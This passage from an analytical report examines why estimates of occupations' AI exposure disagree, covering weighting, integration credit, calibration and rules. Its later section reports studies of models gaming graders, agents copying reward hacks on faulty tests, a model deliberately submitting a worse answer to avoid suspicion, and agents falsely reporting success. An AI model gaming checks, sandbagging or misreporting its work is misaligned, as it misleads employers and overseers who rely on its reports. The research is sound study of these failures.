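Whether chaining or weak links matters more for a given job depends largely on the final check of the work. A firm can tolerate an unreliable step in the middle of a chain if that check is cheap and catches nearly every error, but if errors get through, the least reliable step limits the quality of the finished work.

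### Finding the assumptions in a published index

A paper's formula for an occupation's score usually shows which of these assumptions it makes. A weighted sum treats tasks as independent, whatever the weights. A minimum or a product allows for one low-scoring task to limit the whole job.

Some indices score each task by its hardest part to automate, then combine the scores using weights. Gao and Huang score a task by its least automatable activity, so a task with four activities scored 1 and one scored 0 gets 0, where an average would give 0.8. They then add up the task scores using importance weights, so one activity that is hard to automate can block a task but not a whole job. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, also score a task by its highest barrier, which may be the thinking it requires, the physical work or the regulation. They split "diagnose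 and repair heating systems" into a diagnosis and a physical repair, then weight the two by labour time.

Mouchel and colleagues have their rating models divide each task into parts and label the task by the part that takes up most of the time. This prevents a small, easy part from deciding the label, but it can hide real uses of AI. Their usage-calibrated index rates 23.6% of the tasks with recorded Claude use as unexposed. Most of these tasks include some drafting or paperwork but consist mainly of other work.

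*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) includes a factor that lowers a task's score if a person has to coordinate it with other tasks or handle exceptions. The paper notes that the 2023 measure implicitly sets this factor to 1 for every task.

| What the method does | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Averages task scores, with any fixed weights | AI's performance on one task doesn't affect the value of the others |
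| Takes the lowest score among a task's activities | One activity that AI can't do blocks the task |
| Labels a task by its most time-consuming part | The smaller parts can't change the result |
| Includes a factor for coordination between tasks | AI can't complete some tasks on their own |
| Uses the order of tasks in the workflow | Neighbouring tasks can share a check |

If an index's makers publish their task scores and weights, a reader can test how it treats links between tasks. The reader raises one task's score from 0 to 1 and recalculates the job's score, then repeats this with all the other tasks set to 0. If the job's score rises by the same amount both times, the index treats tasks as independent. If reordering the tasks changes the job's score, the index allows for chains. For the accounts clerk, neither test would show a link between tasks under any of the four weightings, so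 even the time-weighted score of 0.7 doesn't reflect whether an error in entering invoices would spoil the bank matching.

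## Why two estimates of the same jobs disagree

Court reporters have an exposure of 0.96 out of 1 on the 2023 scores and 0.21 on the index that Mouchel and colleagues published in November 2026. Both measures are based on whether AI could halve the time O\*NET tasks take at equivalent quality, so the gap must come from other choices made in the estimates.

The practical way to explain a gap between two estimates is to change one choice at a time and recalculate. Six checks cover most of the possible differences. The first is how each estimate defines exposure, because estimates that count different things may not conflict.

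1. Definition: what counts as exposed, and does the headline number count tasks, hours, jobs or workers?
2. AI system: which abilities did the raters assume AI has?
3. Rater: who or what scored the tasks, and with what information?
4. Integration: how much credit does a task get if AI could speed it up only with further software?
5. Weights: how do task scores combine into a job score?
6. Law and physical access: does the estimate remove tasks that rules or physical demands put out of AI's reach?

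Recalculating is possible only if at least one team has published its task scores. Without those scores, the checks show possible sources of a gap but not how much each contributes.

### What each number counts

Two measures can rank jobs similarly and still give very different levels of exposure. Steele and Cruz built a measure from records of Claude and ChatGPT use that correlates at 0.89 with Anthropic's observed exposure. Yet its average across occupations is 23.6%, compared with 8% for observed exposure. The averages measure different things, because Steele and Cruz wanted to capture what AI could plausibly take on soon. In the Claude half of their measure, they therefore gave tasks with no recorded use 5% instead of zero, and the most heavily used tasks up to 80%. The 5% and 80% figures are their own assumptions.

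Estimates can also cover different technologies. For *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) had a language model rate 18,797 tasks separately for each of 124 economies. The share of tasks exposed ranges from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. These figures cover any available technology, including robots and simple rule-based software. AI is central to roughly 35% of the exposed tasks at the low-income end and more than 70% at the high-income end. China's 61.6% therefore isn't directly comparable with an estimate for language models alone.

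### Which AI system the raters assumed

The 2023 rubric's text-only model is much weaker than the agent in Mouchel and colleagues' 2026 rubric. That agent can browse the web, fill in forms, edit spreadsheets and manage email through the worker's own accounts. A task such as compiling competitors' prices from their websites could reasonably move from "needs further software" in the first rubric to "AI can do this alone" in the second, and both labels would be right for their time. This mismatch comes up often because the 2023 scores are still widely used.

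### Seven models and four versions of an index

Mouchel and colleagues designed their index to show how much such choices matter. Seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rated all 18,796 occupation-task pairs, and the researchers then varied two things.

The first is the context given to the models. Each model rated every task once with only the basic job and task descriptions, and again with relevant news and research passages, six O\*NET ratings of working conditions, and an instruction to label each task by its most time-consuming part.

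The other is calibration, which weights each model's ratings so that the combined score comes as close as possible to Anthropic's usage data. The uncalibrated versions average the seven models' ratings. The table shows how many US workers are in occupations scoring above 0.5 in each version. With the 2023 scores, the number is 36.2 million.

| | Uncalibrated | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Without context | 69.0 million | 49.9 million |
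| With context | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |

The same seven models can therefore produce a count well above the 2023 figure or somewhat below it. The size of each effect also depends on the order of the steps. Adding context removes 30.0 million workers from the count if it comes before calibration and 19.8 million if it comes after. Calibration removes 19.1 million if it comes first and 8.9 million if it comes second. The count falls from 69.0 million to 30.1 million in either order, so anyone who splits a gap into causes should state the order or give both sets of figures.

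Calibration lowers the scores largely because about 92% of the tasks have no recorded use in Anthropic's data, so the best-fitting combination of models favours whichever gives the lowest ratings. Alibaba's Qwen3 had an average rating of 0.205, compared with 0.288 to 0.369 for the other six, and received 51% of the weight. Two models received none. The drop from 39.0 to 30.1 million is therefore only weak evidence that AI can do less than the uncalibrated version implies.

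The effect of context is harder to interpret because Mouchel and colleagues added the passages, the ratings and the instruction together. The ratings include the importance of being exact, so some of the fall may come from models giving lower scores to jobs where errors matter. The design can't separate this from the effect of the instruction to look at the longest part of the task.

A different model would probably also have changed the result, since Yin and colleagues found a 3.6-fold gap between three models. Some evidence favors the newer ratings for ranking tasks. Among the tasks that the 2023 scores rate as feasible, those scores are only slightly better than chance at identifying which ones people use Claude for. Their result is 0.543 on a measure where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.642 to 0.670 for the newer versions. But the seven models are fairly small and were judging much stronger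 systems, and no independent panel of people has validated their labels.

### Credit for software that nobody has built yet

The largest difference between the 2023 scores and the newer ratings is in integration-dependent exposure. GPT-4 put 41.4% of tasks in this class in 2023, while the seven newer models, with context, put between 12% and 24% there. Six of the seven rated more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 did (13.5%), so the newer ratings were not lower in every class.

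The integration weight therefore determines which measure looks higher. The table shows how many million US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5 at each weight. Both 2026 columns use the ratings with context.

| Integration weight | 2023 scores | 2026, uncalibrated | 2026, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| ¼ | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| ½ | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| ¾ | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
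| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The calibrated index counts 3.1 million more workers as exposed than the 2023 scores do if it gives no credit for integration, and 29.1 million fewer if it gives full credit. The same two datasets can therefore show exposure rising or falling, depending on how much credit is given.

Averages make the arithmetic easier to follow than counts, because average exposure is a straight line in the weight w:

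average exposure = direct exposure + w × integration-dependent exposure

Weighted by employment, the results of Mouchel and colleagues give

- 2023 scores: 0.146 + 0.411w
- 2026 calibrated index: 0.172 + 0.169w

When integration-dependent exposure gets the usual weight of one half, the average is about 0.35 for the 2023 scores and 0.26 for the other set. The 2023 scores have a larger integration-dependent class, which raises their average by 0.121 relative to the other set, and lower direct exposure, which lowers it by 0.026, so the gap is about 0.095. The two averages are equal at a weight of about 0.11, and the 2023 average is higher at any weight above that. The same calculation works for any two indices with published averages at weights of 0 and 1.

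Because of the 0.5 cut-off, changing the weight on integration-dependent tasks affects counts of workers much more than averages. A job made up entirely of these tasks scores exactly 0.5 at a weight of 0.5 and just misses the count. Raising the weight to 0.51 adds everyone in that job to the count.

Mouchel and colleagues hold that the right weight depends on what the index is for. A government planning training for the next decade has reason to give more credit to unbuilt software than one deciding whom to help this year. The class also mixes different obstacles. The 2026 rubric puts a task there if AI lacks reliable access to company systems, if the work has to follow compliance rules, or if it takes place in "high assurance environments". A stock report that only needs a database connection gets the same half credit as a prescription check that needs a far lower error rate, though building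 a connection wouldn't necessarily make the prescription check reliable enough. Reliability therefore accounts for some of the largest single gap between these two measures, but the labels don't show how much.

### Which jobs moved

About 65% of occupations score at least 0.05 lower on the calibrated index than on the 2023 scores, and 7% score at least 0.05 higher. The largest changes are these:

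| Occupation | 2023 scores | 2026 calibrated index |
|---|---|---|
| Court reporters | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| General paediatricians | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Market research analysts | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Paralegals | 0.53 | 0.86 |

The newer index gives lower exposure estimates for jobs that depend on physical presence or live interaction, and higher estimates for jobs that consist mostly of documents and analysis. Tasks within one occupation can also move in opposite directions. For lawyers, presenting cases to judges and juries went from needing further software to unexposed, while preparing briefs went from needing further software to directly exposed. Of all the tasks that GPT-4 labelled as needing further software, the newer index treats 41% as unexposed and 18% as directly exposed.

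Neither score for court reporters is convincing. The 0.96 barely accounts for the need to be in the courtroom and produce a record that others can rely on. The 0.21 looks low for a job with so much transcription, which AI does well. The paediatricians' 0.05 may also be too low. Nurses' task of documenting patients' histories scores only 0.20 on the calibrated index even though people use Claude for it, and doctors have similar paperwork.

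These shifts change who would qualify for help. Among the lowest-paid fifth of workers, the share in occupations scoring above 0.5 falls from 4.7% on the 2023 scores to 0.5% on the calibrated index, while among the highest-paid fifth it rises from 34.2% to 38.4%. Part of this change comes from calibrating to one company's users, who mostly do knowledge work. Yin and Ogut found that reweighting platform records to match the workforce can shrink estimated employment effects by 42% to 93%, so the tilt towards well-paid jobs is somewhat suspect.

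Task weights usually matter less. When Steele and Cruz recalculated the 2018 machine-learning scores with and without importance weights, the two versions had a correlation of 0.986. Weights can still move a single job across a cut-off, as they did for the accounts clerk.

### Separating law, physical access and difficulty

A single exposure score can be low because AI can't do the thinking, because the task needs a body, or because a rule prevents AI from doing it. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga rate these three factors separately, each from 0 to 4. Three language models rated 23,850 pairs of tasks and work activities. When their ratings differed, the models rated the pair again after being given one another's reasoning.

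By this estimate, 40.2% of US labour time is open to AI. This work requires at most contextual judgement, meaning a choice on which two competent workers might reasonably differ. It involves no contact with the physical world, and no professional standard or law prevents AI from doing it.

A further 19.6% of labour time falls under such rules. Professional standards and liability cover 11.5%, statutes cover 8.0%, and acts that only a person can perform, such as sworn testimony, cover 0.1%. Ignoring the rules raises the share of work open to AI by only 4.5 points, from 40.2% to 44.7%. Much of the rule-bound work is also physical or too difficult for AI, like a nurse's injections.

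The effect is small because the models assessed whether a rule stops a licensed professional from using AI to help. A doctor who uses AI to read a scan still makes the diagnosis. Far more work would count as blocked if the estimate measured whether AI could replace the doctor. It is also uncertain which tasks are restricted, since the share the models classified that way in 18 licensed occupations ranged from 11% to 44%.

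Changing the other two scales has larger effects:

| What AI is assumed to handle, where no rule applies | Share of labour time |
|---|---|
| Digital work that follows set procedures | 16.2% |
| Also digital work that needs contextual judgement | 40.2% |
| Also tasks that involve sensing or moving around | 50.5% |
| Also handling objects in controlled settings | 65.3% |

The first step, from 16.2% to 40.2%, shows how much the assumed AI system can matter. The paper treats the 40.2% as already within reach, although its March 2026 timeline lists only the 16.2% as reachable "now" and puts the rest about a year away. Raters also disagree most about this step. 47% of the disagreements between the models' difficulty ratings were over whether a task requires following a procedure or using judgement, affecting 18% of all tasks. Stronger reasoning beyond that adds little, because all digital work,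 however hard, comes to 48.9% of labour time before any allowance for rules. Two forecasters who disagree about whether AI will match experts at purely digital work would differ by about 4 points of labour time on this measure.

Whether a task involves the physical world correctly predicts, 81% of the time, whether GPT-4 rated it unexposed in the 2023 scores. Adding the taxonomy's difficulty or rules scales doesn't improve the prediction. The 2023 scores therefore already account for most physical barriers but hardly any legal ones. Someone comparing them with an index that excludes regulated work should adjust for the rules but not subtract physical work twice.

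Access also depends on the country. Garg and colleagues estimate that in low-income economies, 43.2% of task ratings count as exposed under US conditions but not under local ones, compared with 6.7% in high-income economies. Reasons in the model's output include missing machinery and digital records, as well as liability and safety rules.

### Why failure consequences are missing

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga tried a fourth scale, which rated how serious it is to get a task wrong from trivial to catastrophic, but set it aside for later work. They gave three reasons. If AI makes fewer mistakes than people, high stakes are a reason to use it. A single rating mixes how likely a failure is with how bad it would be. And the effort needed to check work changes as professions develop better methods, such as the automated tests used by software developers.

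These are good objections to a single rating, but weaker ones to separate estimates of the error rate (p), the failure loss (L) and the checking cost (V). The 40.2% leaves out all three, so it includes both work where a mistake does little harm and work where it is ruinous.

In the pilot, adding the consequences scale did not improve predictions of which tasks GPT-4 had rated unexposed in 2023. That is what one would expect if the 2023 ratings did not reflect how much damage an error would do, though the test only separates exposed from unexposed tasks.

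### Disagreement is greatest at the top

*Labor Market AI Exposure* (2026), by Gimbel, Kendall and Kulsakdinun of the Budget Lab at Yale, compares seven leading measures. The measures agree least about the most exposed occupations, according to Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's account of the paper. This is a problem because most people consult exposure scores to find out which jobs are most exposed.

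The measures can differ widely in which jobs they rank highest. In the comparison by Steele and Cruz, telephone operators and telemarketers rank highest on the 2023 automation scores, while genetic counsellors and financial examiners rank highest on the abilities-based measure by Felten and colleagues. Wastewater treatment operators score highest on a 2020 measure by Michael Webb, which matches the wording of AI patents to job tasks. Complex jobs score slightly lower on the 2018 machine-learning rubric, and Steele and Cruz think this may be because it gives high-stakes tasks low marks.

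The November index suggests why the bottom of the list is more stable. When Mouchel and colleagues converted their calibrated scores back into classes, 98% of the tasks that GPT-4 had rated unexposed stayed unexposed, but only 35% of the directly exposed tasks and 41% of the integration-dependent ones kept their class. Some of that movement is an artefact, since a combined score reaches the top class only if most of the weighted ratings agree. Even so, nearly everyone can see that a chatbot can't lay bricks, whereas raters can reasonably disagree about whether AI can halve the time a paralegal needs, because they may assume different software, quality standards and checking times.

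### Causes and sizes

The table lists the causes with the sizes that researchers have measured. The figures use different units and can't be added together.

| Cause | Size where known | Is reliability part of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Average exposure of 8% or 23.6% for two measures with a correlation of 0.89 (Steele and Cruz) | Sometimes, if only one definition sets a quality standard |
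| AI system assumed | 16.2% or 40.2% of labour time (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga) | Partly, since stronger systems also make fewer errors on a given task |
| Model doing the rating | 3.6-fold gap in average exposure (Yin and colleagues) | Probably, since each model has to guess error rates and checking time |
| Context given to the rater | 19.8 to 30.0 million fewer workers above 0.5 (Mouchel and colleagues) | Possibly, through the rating for exactness |
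| Calibration to use | 8.9 to 19.1 million fewer workers above 0.5 (Mouchel and colleagues) | Only indirectly, if errors put people off using AI |
| Integration weight | 5.5 to 74.1 million workers on the 2023 scores, 8.6 to 45.0 million on the calibrated index (Mouchel and colleagues) | Yes, but the labels mix it with missing software |
| Task weights | Correlation of 0.986 with and without importance weights (Steele and Cruz) | No |
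| Platform's users | Estimated employment effects 42% to 93% smaller after reweighting (Yin and Ogut) | No |
| Law and professional rules | 44.7% or 40.2% of labour time (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga) | Partly, where rules exist because errors cause harm |
| Physical access | 40.2% of labour time, or 65.3% if AI could also sense, move and handle objects in controlled settings (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga) | Mostly no |
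| Failure consequences | Not measured | Yes, entirely |

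## Whether alignment failures explain the disagreement

AI unreliability contributes to most of the gaps between exposure estimates, usually alongside other factors such as missing software or a rater's guess about how long checking takes. A bolder hypothesis is that one kind of unreliability, alignment failures, is the main cause. On this view, some methods assume that an AI system does what the user asked and reports honestly on the result, while others pick up the cases in which it doesn't and so produce lower estimates.

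### The case for the hypothesis

A rater scoring the task of preparing a company's monthly accounts will probably picture an AI system that prepares them, perhaps with a few mistakes. Few raters would picture one that reconciles half the ledger and reports that everything balances, and the 2023 rubric doesn't require them to. An accountant who has received one such report will check every later one line by line, or go back to doing the accounts by hand. Recorded use is then lower than the rubric scores, and neither dataset shows why.

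Several earlier findings fit this explanation. By the rubric scores, 94% of computing tasks are feasible for AI, but Anthropic's records cover only 33%. On nearly half of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than experts thought necessary, and many of the workers who had worries about AI cited its reliability. In Zapier's tests, office agents reported success on most of the tasks they failed, which a rater could not have guessed from a one-sentence task description.

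Eloundou and colleagues raised this idea when they published the most widely used scores, naming fabrication and misalignment among the things adoption may depend on. They found the need for human oversight hard to predict, especially on tasks where models match or surpass people, and expected users to learn over time when to trust the output. Their scores account for none of this. If the hypothesis is right, the gap between the scores and actual use is partly due to the fabrication and misalignment that the scores leave out.

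### What a false report does to the cost comparison

A system that hides or misreports its errors lowers the detection rate (d). In the client-report example, the AI gets 30% of reports wrong and a ten-minute check catches 90% of those. Suppose half of the wrong reports come with a false assurance, such as a note that the system has checked every figure against the source. If the checker catches only 10% of these but still catches 90% of the other wrong reports, d falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

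The table shows the cost per report when a missed error costs $500. The person working alone costs $70.

| | d = 0.9 | d = 0.7 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the AI and checking | $11.00 | $11.00 | $11.00 |
| Redoing caught errors | $16.20 | $12.60 | $9.00 |
| Damage from missed errors | $15.00 | $45.00 | $75.00 |
| Total with AI | $42.20 | $68.60 | $95.00 |
| Worker's time per report | 26.2 minutes | 22.6 minutes | 19 minutes |

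As d falls, delegation goes from saving $27.80 a report to losing $25, even though the AI's error rate stays at 30%. Delegation loses money once d is below about 69%. If d stayed at 90%, the error rate would have to rise to 81% to cause the same loss. The fall in d also raises the accuracy required for this task from 43% to 79%, although the task and its consequences are unchanged.

The worker spends less time on the task, as happens with sloppy checking, so the task looks more exposed on a 50% time test even though delegating it has become a bad idea.

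A worker who knows about the false assurances would check for longer. Under Huang and colleagues' detection function, someone who catches half the errors in ten minutes needs about 33 minutes to catch 90%. Each report then takes her 49 minutes and costs about $65, barely less than doing it by hand. Two raters could therefore agree on how often the AI is wrong and still rate the task differently. One who assumes honest reporting would put it at 26 minutes and call it exposed, while one who allows for false reports would put it at 49 minutes and call it unexposed.

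### Evidence that such failures happen

The best-controlled evidence concerns AI systems that aim to please whoever or whatever scores them. These systems are hard to identify because, as long as the grader rewards good work, they behave identically to systems that aim to do the job. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished between the two aims in snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a reinforcement-learning run.

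1. They made two copies of the same snapshot.
2. They trained each copy on invented documents about what the automated grader rewards and what OpenAI's leadership wants. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership prefers honesty. In the other set, the preferences are reversed.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.
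4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise, over about 300 runs.

Researchers used training to plant the beliefs about what the grader rewards, because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test. A snapshot from early in training broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, which suggests that this sort of training can itself teach a model to do what it believes the grader rewards.

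These snapshots had no safety training and OpenAI never released them, so the 87% doesn't show how often a commercial product fails to do what it said it would. The direction of the result matters more. Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to grow as developers do more reinforcement learning, because working out what the grader rewards raises a model's score in almost any training exercise. They also recount a case of a model acting in a way that would lower the detection rate. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Mythos obtained the answers to a problem without authorisation, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

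Cheating can also pass from one AI system to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents on programming problems. Each problem included a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test, and an honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

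Of the agents working alone, 7% broke the rule. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code, marked as accepted or rejected. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced the cheating but did not stop it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Adding a single sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted raised the number who cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68.

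The effect was far from universal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. A warning from an honest agent cut cheating sharply. In networks of 256 agents, none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated on it. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming tasks, so the 94% figure comes from a severe test rather than from ordinary office work.

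A milder failure is guessing when the honest answer is "I don't know". *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, asks 6,000 factual questions in six fields. It rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, but doesn't penalise refusals. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it didn't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

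Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. At a rate of 59%, the first gives about 24 wrong answers and declines to answer the other 16 questions. At 4%, the second gives about two wrong answers and declines to answer 38. Someone using the first model has to check 84 answers to find the 24 wrong ones, while someone using the second could reasonably rely on its answers without checking them for all but the most serious purposes.

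The last piece of evidence is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026 but scrapped after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised scope and one about reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

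According to Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the cancelled model was supposed to be much better at working without human help. So honesty can get worse while capability improves. It can also improve from one model to the next. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). These press accounts give no failure rates, so readers cannot derive an error rate or a detection rate from them.

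### Where the line with ordinary error is unclear

A failure is alignment-related only if the system could have done better. One way to test this is to keep the system the same and change something unrelated to its skill. If its behavior changes, a lack of skill did not cause the failure. The o3 experiment is a good test of this kind because the two copies came from the same snapshot and differed only in what they had learned about the grader.

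Vaid's experiments meet it less cleanly because, although the model's weights never changed, an agent that sees a teammate cheat learns how to cheat as well as whether cheating is acceptable. To separate the two effects, Vaid showed agents the same cheat under different labels, and far more of them copied it when it was labeled "accepted". This suggests that permission was part of the cause, but most agents also copied a cheat marked as rejected, so learning the method probably mattered too.

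Conversely, a weak system can look honest because it lacks the skill that some cheating takes. Vaid cites an earlier study by Hu and colleagues, who warned that a model may copy few cheats because they are hard for it to implement.

Guessing is even harder to classify. A model that gives a wrong date may be unable to tell that it doesn't know the date, which would make this a capability failure. But in an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. Such a small model can hardly have the best knowledge of its own limits, so the rate must depend partly on how readily a model's training leads it to decline to answer, which looks more like an alignment matter.

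OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports tests of the model, covers hallucinations in one chapter and deceptive interactions with users in another, under alignment. One of the deception tests involves a broken search tool. The model presumably can't do the task without a working tool, so the test measures only whether the model admits this.

Many workplace failures come without such a test. When GPT-6 Astra presented missing answers as a finding in Epoch AI's trial, it may have failed to notice that its own setting had caused them, or it may have had the information and written the more impressive conclusion. A manager who relied on the conclusion would lose the same amount of money either way, so the distinction doesn't matter for the cost comparison, but it affects whether better alignment or better skill would fix the problem.

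### What should follow if the hypothesis is true

If false reports cause the disagreement between estimates, three things should follow.

If alignment failures explain the disagreement, it should be greatest for work that is hard to check. When a checker can see at a glance whether the output is right, as with a simple chart, the detection rate stays close to 100% whatever the AI claims about its work. A false report matters when the checker has to rely on it, for example after an analysis with many steps.

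If alignment failures explain the disagreement, changing the rater should make little difference, because how honestly a system reports doesn't depend on whether GPT-5 or Gemini applies the rubric. Raters using the same rubric should give similar scores, and the gap between those scores and records of use should stay about the same size.

Finally, the gap between exposure scores and actual use should shrink if models become more honest but no more capable. The 2023 rubric doesn't account for honesty, so its scores wouldn't change. Workers would catch more errors, or catch them faster, so use would rise towards the scores.

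### Are the gaps in work that is hard to check?

The evidence that alignment failures explain the disagreement is mixed. Some findings support it. Yin and colleagues' rating models disagreed most about jobs that mix mental and physical work and about supervisory jobs, where it is hard to verify whether somebody has managed a team well. Nearly half of the disagreements over difficulty in Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's ratings were about whether a task needs judgement, which is harder to check, or only a procedure. Adoption is also low in caring and safety work. Catalini and colleagues argue that early adoption clustered where people can check output in seconds, but this is an interpretation of which products succeeded, not a measurement across tasks.

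Other findings count against the hypothesis. Software is among the easiest work to check, because programmers can run automated tests, yet computing has one of the widest published gaps between feasible and observed exposure. Vaid's results weaken this objection, because his agents cheated by satisfying a test. But clerical work also has high exposure scores and low use, even though a clerk can check an invoice entry against the invoice.

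The changes between the 2023 scores and Mouchel and colleagues' 2026 index are also hard to explain by alignment failures. If evidence of misreporting were pulling the newer estimates down, scores should have fallen for paralegals and market research analysts, who produce documents in which false claims are hard to find. Their scores were instead among those that rose most, on an index that the researchers had fitted to records of actual use.

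A direct test would take little work. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index includes a rating of whether someone can verify each task's result, and the 2023 labels and Anthropic's usage records both cover O\*NET tasks. A researcher could sort the tasks by that rating and see whether the gap between the 2023 rubric scores and recorded use widens as verification gets harder. The rating concerns checking by developers rather than busy workers, but it would be a reasonable start.

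### Do the gaps survive a change of rater?

Alignment failures mostly don't explain the disagreement. In Yin and colleagues' study, changing the model that applied the rubric changed average estimated exposure 3.6-fold. The models were all scoring the same imagined AI system, so differences in its conduct can't explain the gap.

The gap between judged exposure and actual use also depends on the rater. Average exposure ranges from 14% to 51% across the models Yin and colleagues used as raters, while observed exposure averages about 8%, so the gap ranges from about 6 to 43 points. The comparison is rough because the two averages count different things, but a gap that varies sevenfold with the choice of rater can't be mainly a measure of how AI behaves. Every rater's average is still above observed exposure, and alignment failures could explain some of that difference.

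The models' ratings may differ because each model assumes a different amount of misreporting, but the labels don't record any such assumption. A simpler explanation is that the models differ in their estimates of how much AI can do and how long checking takes.

Some of the largest gaps between estimates arise even when the task labels are the same. Varying the integration weight alone can change the number of highly exposed US workers more than tenfold. The fall from Frey and Osborne's 47% to Arntz and colleagues' 9% also came from a single set of labels, years before there were chatbots that could misreport. Reliability may play a small part in the first gap, because the newer rubric's integration class includes work that needs high assurance, but otherwise both gaps come from differences in arithmetic and definitions.

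### Does the gap shrink when honesty improves?

No exposure or adoption study, from Eloundou and colleagues to Bick and colleagues, varies how honest the AI is while holding its capability fixed. The third prediction, the one that would distinguish this hypothesis from competing ones, is therefore untested.

Comparing successive models can't replace the experiment. GPT-6 Astra drew fewer misalignment flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was also more capable, so either difference could have caused any rise in use after its release. GPT-6.1 Astra would have been more informative because its capability and honesty moved in opposite directions, but OpenAI kept it from customers, so usage records can't reflect it. Companies generally try to hold back the models that misreport most, which limits how much misreporting can affect the records.

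In the laboratory studies, by contrast, Højmark et al. and Vaid changed how a system behaved while keeping its abilities nearly constant. But no workers used the output, and neither measured adoption.

### Misreporting that nobody notices

A deeper problem with the hypothesis is that misreporting lowers use only when people discover it, and a successful false report goes undiscovered. The worker in the client-report example doesn't know that d has fallen to 0.5, so she has no reason to stop delegating. Her reports now take 19 minutes instead of 26. The task is exposed under the rubric, the usage records show her using AI for it, and an experiment that timed her would find a larger saving than before. All three methods therefore agree, even though her employer loses $25 on each report.

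Studies of how people use AI advice suggest this is a real possibility. Huang and colleagues cite experiments and field evidence that workers rely on AI more for harder and less predictable tasks, even where it is less accurate, and check it less when they are tired, overloaded or short of time. If so, AI use may decline least in some of the settings where false reports do the most damage.

Catalini and colleagues expect the same across the economy. They describe AI agents that meet their employer's metrics without doing what the employer wanted. If firms deploy such agents without checking their work, recorded activity rises while its real value falls. Their argument is theoretical, but it contradicts the hypothesis because it implies that misaligned output increases measured use.

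Both effects could operate at different times. An employer might rely on an AI system's false reports about a task for a year, discover an expensive mistake, and ban the system for that task. Usage records would show high use and then a sudden drop, so whether they agreed with the rubric scores would depend on the month. The published records cover periods too short to reveal this pattern. The records used for observed exposure, for example, cover two months of 2025.

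### Ordinary error, slow adoption and rules

Ordinary AI errors can explain a good deal of the disagreement without any dishonesty. Delegating the $5,000 client report pays only if the AI gets no more than 27% of reports wrong, and in Mertens and colleagues' tests even the best models failed on roughly 30% of tasks of about an hour and a half. An employer who knew this would keep expensive work with people even if the AI faithfully reported every failure.

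Many of the failures in the Remote Labor Index, such as empty folders, were also obvious and need no hidden variable to explain them. The index's results are a further problem for the hypothesis. If systems tailor their behavior to their graders, as the o3 snapshots did, AI should look better in tests than in everyday work, but tests on complete projects give some of the lowest figures in the literature.

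Slow adoption explains another part. In Bick and colleagues' survey, people doing the same task differed in whether they used AI. A given system misreports at much the same rate whoever uses it, so its behavior alone can't explain why some people use it and others don't. Differences in how well people check its work could explain this, but so could employers' rules, access and habit, for which surveys already provide direct evidence.

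Law and professional standards have a smaller measured effect, 4.5 points of US labour time in Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's estimate. Regulators might eventually relax some of these rules if a system proved honest. Meanwhile, a pharmacist has to sign for the prescription even if the software is truthful.

Alignment-related failures can't be the main explanation for the disagreement between exposure estimates, because the largest measured gaps come from differences in definitions, raters and integration credit, and appear even when every estimate describes the same AI behaving in the same way. False reports may well contribute to the remaining gap, between what raters think AI can do and what people use it for. The 2026 evidence makes this more plausible than it was in 2023, but their share could be anything from negligible to substantial.

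### Two experiments that would narrow it down

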